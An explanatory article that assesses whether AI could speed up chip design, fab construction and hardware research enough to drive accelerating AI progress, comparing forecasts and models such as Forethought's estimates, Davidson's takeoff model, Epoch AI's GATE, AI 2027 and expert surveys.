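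Testing may offer larger savings. Wang describes a study of NXP chips in which researchers proposed dropping 42–74% of the individual tests for some products. The share of testing time saved may be smaller, because some tests take much longer than others. Dropping tests may also mean that customers receive more faulty chips.

Simulators are also least reliable for new materials, where they would be most useful. They are accurate for familiar materials because engineers can check them against years of measurements, which do not exist for new ones. Even Lam Research's simulation of etching, an established technique, did not exactly match a real process. AI is therefore likely to replace experiments for small adjustments to existing processes well before it can replace them for new materials.

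### Can robots build the factories?

Robots could shorten construction directly. If they halved the 24 months of construction as well, the total time in the example would fall from the original 60 months to 24, a 2.5-fold gain. Forethought goes further, arguing that in the chip production loop, twice as many robots could build twice as many robots and fabs, and that output would more than double if they also improved robot technology. It estimates about an 80% chance that this loop could sustain acceleration by itself.

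The basic doubling argument is sound, since two identical fabs can make twice as many chips as one if both get their supplies. But the estimate assumes robots that can do all the work and leaves out regulation and conflict, all of which matter a great deal for estimating when the loop could start. Forethought expects this loop to be the last that AI automates, partly because robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

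Automated vehicles already carry wafers between machines in modern fabs, but people are harder to replace in construction, installation and maintenance. A large fab can contain 2,000 machines, each with about 50 connections for power, gases and other supplies, according to Semiconductor Digest. Many of these roughly 100,000 connections are in tight spaces.

Robots have publicly shown much less of this ability. In November 2025 the robot maker Figure reported that its humanoid robots had worked for more than 1,250 hours at a BMW plant and loaded over 90,000 metal parts for welding. The robots repeated one task at a prepared station, whereas installing a fab's machines requires many different tasks in places that change as the work proceeds. Better AI models may close this gap quickly, but success at loading parts is weak evidence that they will.

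The building is also the cheaper part of a fab. Equipment accounts for over 80% of the investment, according to Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction*, while VerWey puts the building at 20–40%. Robots that built it for free would save at most 40% of the fab's cost, and the chipmaker would still need the machines. An EUV machine has 100,000 parts from 5,000 suppliers, and ASML reportedly makes only about 15% of it in-house. To double the supply of these machines, robots would have to raise output at many of those suppliers as well as at ASML.

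Construction time also limits how much the chip production loop can add to growth. Suppose robots can do everything, and every three years the existing fabs and robots produce enough new ones to double capacity. Capacity then grows by

2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26 times a year

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has recently grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Construction alone could match that rate only if each three-year round multiplied capacity about 16-fold. Sales can grow this fast today partly because existing production lines are being converted to AI chips and each new chip is more powerful. Growth from conversion will eventually run out, because lines that already make AI chips can't be converted again.

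Much faster construction would change this. If robots could double capacity every six months, it would grow fourfold each year, even without better chips. Forethought points out that fruit flies can double their numbers, and therefore their brains, within days, so physics allows complex machinery to copy itself quickly. It concedes that artificial factories may not be able to make general-purpose chips that fast. Exyte estimates that a fab in Taiwan takes an average of 19 months from permitting and design to handover, and it then needs more time to reach full production.

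## How have forecasters judged the loop?

In some forecasts of self-improving AI, AI improves chips along with software, while in others the stock of chips stays fixed, usually because the forecaster expects software to change faster than anyone can build a factory. Leaving hardware out for that reason is a judgement about timing, so it is little evidence of how strong the chip technology loop is.

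### Models in which AI improves chips

Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023, from the *Takeoff speeds report*, was an early attempt to model spending, software, chips and the automation of research together. In the model, AI can do more tasks as effective compute grows. Developers get more effective compute by spending more and by improving software and chips, and AI gradually takes over the research on both. Davidson estimated about a 50% chance that AI would go from being able to do 20% of cognitive work to all of it in less than three years, and about a 25% chance that this would take less than one year.

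Chips mattered in this model because its estimate of the compute required was so high. Davidson's median estimate for training an AI that could do all cognitive work was 10³⁶ operations with 2020 software. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a later model of AI and the world economy, puts the largest training run at the start of 2025 at about 5 × 10²⁵, roughly ten orders of magnitude less. Software progress since 2020 had closed about two orders of magnitude of that gap. If software can contribute only about four more, which is GATE's default limit, better chips and higher spending have to supply the rest. A forecaster who thinks a thousand times today's compute would be enough would expect hardware to matter much less.

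Davidson also assumed that a better chip comes into use about a year after the research behind it. A year is plausible for a redesigned circuit but much too short for anything that needs a new factory. His model predates the AI agents that now write most of the code at AI companies, so its forecast dates are mainly of historical interest. Later work still uses the model's structure and its r of 5.2 for chip research.

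Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) is unusual in giving the chip technology loop its own probability. Forethought thinks it about 65% likely that this loop could sustain acceleration without better software or more factories. Adding the software loop raises the figure to 75%, and adding chip production raises it to 90%. Forethought calls the 65% very rough and the whole text a rough research note. It defines acceleration as each step in capability, such as from GPT-3 to GPT-4, taking less time than the step before, so even a slight and gradual speed-up would count.

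The 75% is lower than it might appear. Forethought gives the software loop a 50% chance by itself. If the two loops were independent, the chance that at least one could sustain acceleration would be

1 − 0.50 × 0.35 ≈ 83%

But the loops share some weaknesses. If extra intelligence helps little with research, for example, both are weaker. On the other hand, two loops that are too weak to accelerate alone can still accelerate together. Forethought's estimate reflects both considerations but comes without a calculation.

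All these probabilities start from a world in which AI has already taken over the research. They also set aside regulation, cultural constraints and any deliberate attempt to slow AI down. Forethought says that the real likelihood is lower but does not estimate by how much. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI takes over chip research by some date, and a 70% chance that people then let the loop run. The 65% would shrink to

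0.60 × 0.70 × 0.65 ≈ 27%

The first two numbers are invented, but they show how much the conditions matter. Some human obstacles are already visible. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Over three years, such opposition has led to the cancellation of projects worth $85 billion. Some will presumably go ahead elsewhere, so the lost capacity is smaller than the total suggests.

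### Why GATE expects less from hardware research

GATE links AI development to the world economy. Investment pays for chips and research, which make AI able to do more work, which raises output and pays for further investment. For hardware, the model uses a version of Jones's equation:

(dH/dt)/H = θ × H^(−φ) × I^λ

H is the number of operations that a dollar of hardware buys per year, I is yearly spending on hardware research, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ, 0.14 by default, describes how much an increase in spending immediately speeds up progress, so it is different from r. Doubling the research budget makes chips improve 2^0.14 times as fast, or about 10% faster.

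Epoch AI derived the 0.14 from data on Stockfish, a chess program, rather than on chips, because the Stockfish data were by far the best available. It started with an estimate of 0.4 for how progress on Stockfish responds to the amount of human work. It then multiplied this by 0.35, an estimate of how much research labour grows when spending grows, because more money does not buy proportionally more research. Epoch AI says it follows the Stockfish estimate only weakly, and users can set λ anywhere from 0.0625 to 1.

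The other exponent, φ, plays the part of β in Jones's equation. Epoch AI calculated it from Davidson's return of 5.2:

φ = 0.4 / 5.2 ≈ 0.077

GATE seems to count the difficulty of turning money into research twice. Davidson measured research by inflation-adjusted spending, so his 5.2 already includes any such difficulty. GATE treats 5.2 as a return to labour and then applies the discount of 0.35. Its ratio λ/φ for spending is therefore 1.8, about a third of the historical figure it started from.

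The table shows how fast price-performance would grow just after research spending increases. It starts from GATE's initial rate, which multiplies price-performance by about 1.32 a year.

| Research spending | Yearly growth with λ = 0.14 | Yearly growth with λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.32 times | 1.32 times |
| Doubled | 1.35 times | 1.44 times |
| Ten times as high | 1.46 times | 2.0 times |
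| A hundred times as high | 1.69 times | 5.7 times |

These rates decline as chips improve, partly because of φ and partly because GATE caps operations per dollar at 100,000 times today's level. Once chips are ten times as good as today's, keeping up the original pace takes about 17 times the original research budget. That budget is roughly $100 billion a year in GATE, so the required spending would be about $1.7 trillion a year.

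Using money as the input matters even more than the 0.14. With constant spending, each doubling of price-performance in GATE takes about 5% longer than the one before, even before the ceiling has any effect. If AI did all the research and cheaper chips supplied proportionally more AI researchers, the 0.4 for labour would apply to a workforce that grows with H, and each doubling would take about 20% less time than the one before. Epoch AI's estimates therefore imply either a slowdown or an acceleration, depending on whether a research dollar buys more research work as chips get cheaper. GATE counts only dollars, so it doesn't have to track human and AI researchers separately. Its feedback loop runs through economic output instead.

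In GATE, adding chips quickly is also expensive. At the default settings, new computing power costs about 18 times as much if the stock of chips triples within a year as it does if the stock grows slowly. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025 without a premium anywhere near that large. The setting may better suit a later period, when manufacturers have few production lines left to convert to AI chips.

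*GATE* also has no explicit limit on electricity supply and assumes that a single planner invests optimally, so it may be too optimistic about how smoothly AI will expand. But it leaves out what AI could do for research outside chips and software, which Epoch AI says may make the model's economic estimates too conservative. A materials discovery can enter the model only as a result of hardware research spending.

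### Why do so many forecasts hold chips fixed?

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a September 2026 paper by more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, concentrates on software for two reasons. AI is getting better at AI research especially quickly, and developers can use an improved model to work on the next one almost immediately, whereas hardware improvements typically require years of manufacturing and construction.

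This difference matters in the paper's own calculation, which assumes that AI has fully automated AI research and uses research returns from three areas of AI where earlier estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as today, while a new chip factory begun at the start would still be under construction.

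A redesigned chip from an existing factory could arrive in time but would probably contribute only modestly, so leaving it out of the paper matters little if the software loop is this fast. The case for ignoring hardware is weaker if the loop is slower. The paper's conclusion acknowledges that AI-driven hardware improvements would make an intelligence explosion more likely, and mentions chip design and robots that build chips.

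Tadepalli holds physical compute fixed for a similar reason, saying that it is unlikely to be part of the feedback loop on the short timescales that worry people. This is a reasonable way to study a software explosion, which occurs in 49% of his simulations. If hardware could also grow, a slower explosion could still occur in some of the other 51%.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, treats hardware as a secondary driver of AI progress. In its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, AI takes over coding and then AI research, and becomes superintelligent within about a year. The scenario depends on more and better chips, and the accompanying compute forecast projects that chips will improve by a factor of about 1.35 a year and production will grow by a factor of about 1.65. AI does not speed up either trend before the software explosion. Superintelligent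 AI directs a rapid build-up of robots and factories only afterwards.

The group's later AI Futures Model, published in December 2025, also leaves out the automation of hardware research and chip production. Its developers acknowledge that these have longer lead times than software, but suggest that they might make a substantial difference in as little as a year.

All these software forecasts may depend on hardware in a less obvious way. Researchers estimated the returns to software research from years in which compute was growing very fast. As the September paper notes, some improvements work well only at large scale, so part of the credit may belong to the extra chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case:

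C = min(A, T) × T

C is AI capability, A is algorithm quality, and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing, and C stays at T² until compute increases. Doubling compute would then raise this limit fourfold. The real constraint is probably less strict, but if compute does limit the gains from algorithms in this way, a software explosion on a fixed stock of chips would end early, and better hardware would matter more than the software-only models imply.

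### Nine per cent against fifteen

Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether today's software loop is strong enough to sustain acceleration. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on AI capability) > 1

They estimate the return to research at 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score, and find that algorithmic improvements affect it with a strength of about 6.5. The unknown quantity in the middle therefore has to exceed

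1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.15

Each extra point on the index must raise research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 are one point apart.

For comparison, the index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.8. At the beginning, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster at all. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that it made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is

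4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken more than a ninefold gain over the same period.

The 9% is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and their labour is only one input to research. But it averages over a period in which the effect was growing, so the latest points may have had a larger effect than the early ones. In a note for METR, a non-profit organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of the nine co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

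The calculation holds compute fixed and leaves hardware research to future work. It is easy to see what hardware could change. Suppose that AI does raise software research by 9% per point, and that chip research has an r of 1.7, the cautious figure calculated earlier from the historical data. AI would then have to raise chip research by only about 4% per point, because

1 × 0.09 + 1.7 × 0.04 ≈ 0.16

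which is just above the threshold. Nobody has measured AI's effect on chip engineers in these units. The chips would also arrive years after the research, so meeting the condition would not mean that acceleration was about to start. But the finding that the loop is currently too weak applies only to software.

### More chips through money and robots

80,000 Hours divides people who expect AI to keep improving into two camps. The first, often people from mathematics, philosophy, physics or computer science, expects steady progress followed by a software explosion lasting 3 to 12 months. Its typical scenario is *AI 2027*. The second, which includes many economists, expects chips and robots to drive a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years. Its typical model is GATE.

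In the economists' version of the loop, AI can get more compute without a scientific breakthrough. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and does work worth $20 or more in that time. Its owner would want as many such chips as possible, and the profits would pay for them. 80,000 Hours considers the evidence for this hardware loop stronger than for the software loop, but the hardware loop depends on AI that can do an employee's work.

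Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then both at Epoch AI, argued in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that research accounts for a fairly small part of economic growth, and that investment in machines and buildings also matters a great deal. They think research jobs require so many different abilities that AI able to do them could already do most other jobs. On this view the wider economy would change before AI could run a semiconductor laboratory, and the chip technology loop would start late.

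This argument is more convincing for laboratories than for circuit design, where AI already does useful work that software can check. It is also little help in judging which loop would be faster once both were running.

Robots would have the largest effect on the economy. According to 80,000 Hours, one of Epoch AI's models shows output growing by 30% a year if general-purpose robots cost less than $10,000. That would be extraordinary for an economy but fairly slow for computing. If AI's share of spending stayed the same and price-performance kept improving at its usual rate, the compute that developers could buy would grow by

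1.30 × 1.35 ≈ 1.76 times a year

Sales of AI computing power have recently grown faster than this, by a factor of about 2.5 a year, because AI is taking a growing share of investment. That share cannot rise forever, so broad automation would matter most once AI spending had become too large to keep growing faster than the rest of the economy.

### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagree with both camps. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI's effects will unfold over decades, as those of electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting people to adopt it. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to reorganise their buildings and work to suit the motors. There is a limit to how fast people and organisations can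 change, however quickly AI researchers find new methods, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

Their argument is weakest for chip purchases, because data centre operators replace their processors quickly and readily adopt faster ones. It applies better to chip factories. TSMC, for example, plans to wait until 2030 to use lithography machines that became available in 2024. It also applies well to power plants, where a new design has to satisfy regulators, lenders and neighbours.

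In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor also question whether more research output means faster science, suggesting that scientists may already be producing papers faster than their fields can absorb them. The large volume of AI-written mathematics in 2026 fits this concern. An AI that reads and checks papers could solve part of the problem, but new materials would still need physical tests.

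They do not estimate a probability for the hardware loop. Their view implies that it would be slow, because people always delay at least one link. A sceptic could reply that competition between a few very rich companies gives them an unusually strong reason to adopt new technology. TSMC's long queue of customers suggests that these companies are limited for now by supply rather than by unwillingness to change.

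### What have panels been asked?

The broadest relevant question comes from a late-2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) by Katja Grace and colleagues. A random subset of respondents judged the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within less than five years. Their median answer was that there was "about an even chance" that the argument was broadly correct.

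The question covers all research, including research on chips and energy, so it comes closer to covering the whole loop than most forecasts do. But it assumes that AI already does nearly all research, and it does not separate acceleration due to software from acceleration due to hardware. The respondents were also experts in AI, not in chip factories. 80,000 Hours reports a more cautious answer to another question, a 10% chance that AI becomes vastly more capable than humans within two years of reaching their level.

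METR's pilot study of August 2025 covered a shorter period. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting competitions, gave 8%.

Effective compute includes hardware, but this question is a poor test of the hardware loop. Better chips currently account for about a ninth of the growth in effective compute. If everything else continued at its present pace, chip price-performance would have to improve about 18 times as fast to triple total growth. The panel could therefore expect AI to double the pace of chip research and still answer "no". The deadline is also too soon for most new manufacturing processes.

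Individual forecasts also tend to be about AI models. Cunningham and colleagues quote Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who in May 2026 estimated a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system could build its own successor without human help. That successor would be a new model running on chips that people and their machines had made.

Most public forecasts of when fusion will supply power come from the companies developing it. In a 2023 survey by their trade group, the Fusion Industry Association, a majority expected the first fusion plant to supply a grid by 2035. These companies need to convince investors, and the field has missed earlier target dates.

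Some older forecasts have resolved, including several from a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, in which superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about several fields. The institute's 2025 check of the early results found that superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that score in July 2025. Both groups had overestimated progress on hydrogen made with clean electricity, which they expected to become much cheaper by 2024 than it did.

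The forecasters were thus too pessimistic about a purely digital task and too optimistic about an industrial one. A few questions cannot establish a rule, but the hardware loop includes both digital and industrial steps. Forecasters who repeated these errors would expect AI to take too long to design a better chip or propose a new material, and would expect manufacturing the result to take too little time.

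No published forecast appears to cover the whole loop, in which a scientific discovery by AI leads to a working device, then to installed compute, and then to AI that is better at making the next discovery. Forethought covers how better chips lead to better AI, but not the chance that a particular discovery reaches a factory. Fusion forecasts go only as far as the power plant. Multiplying separate forecasts together would not give a sound estimate for the whole loop, because a single AI advance or shortage could affect several links at once.

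### Which assumptions matter most?

Much of the disagreement is about how much software can improve before new chips arrive. If software improvements can make AI research ten times as fast within 17 months, the hardware loop starts afterwards, with far more capable AI to run it. If software progress needs ever larger experiments, AI developers will have to wait for hardware, and models of slower progress become more realistic.

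Forecasters also disagree about what AI can replace in hardware research. Forethought thinks plentiful AI labour would probably be enough to accelerate progress. In GATE, progress depends on spending, and each extra dollar has a small effect. An experiment on a real production line that compared chip development with and without plentiful AI labour would do more to settle this disagreement than another estimate from Moore's law or a chess program.

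Finally, Forethought leaves regulation and resistance out of its probabilities, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect the outcome to depend mainly on how fast institutions change. Someone could accept every technical estimate behind the 65% and still expect a slow loop, because each new factory and power line needs permission.
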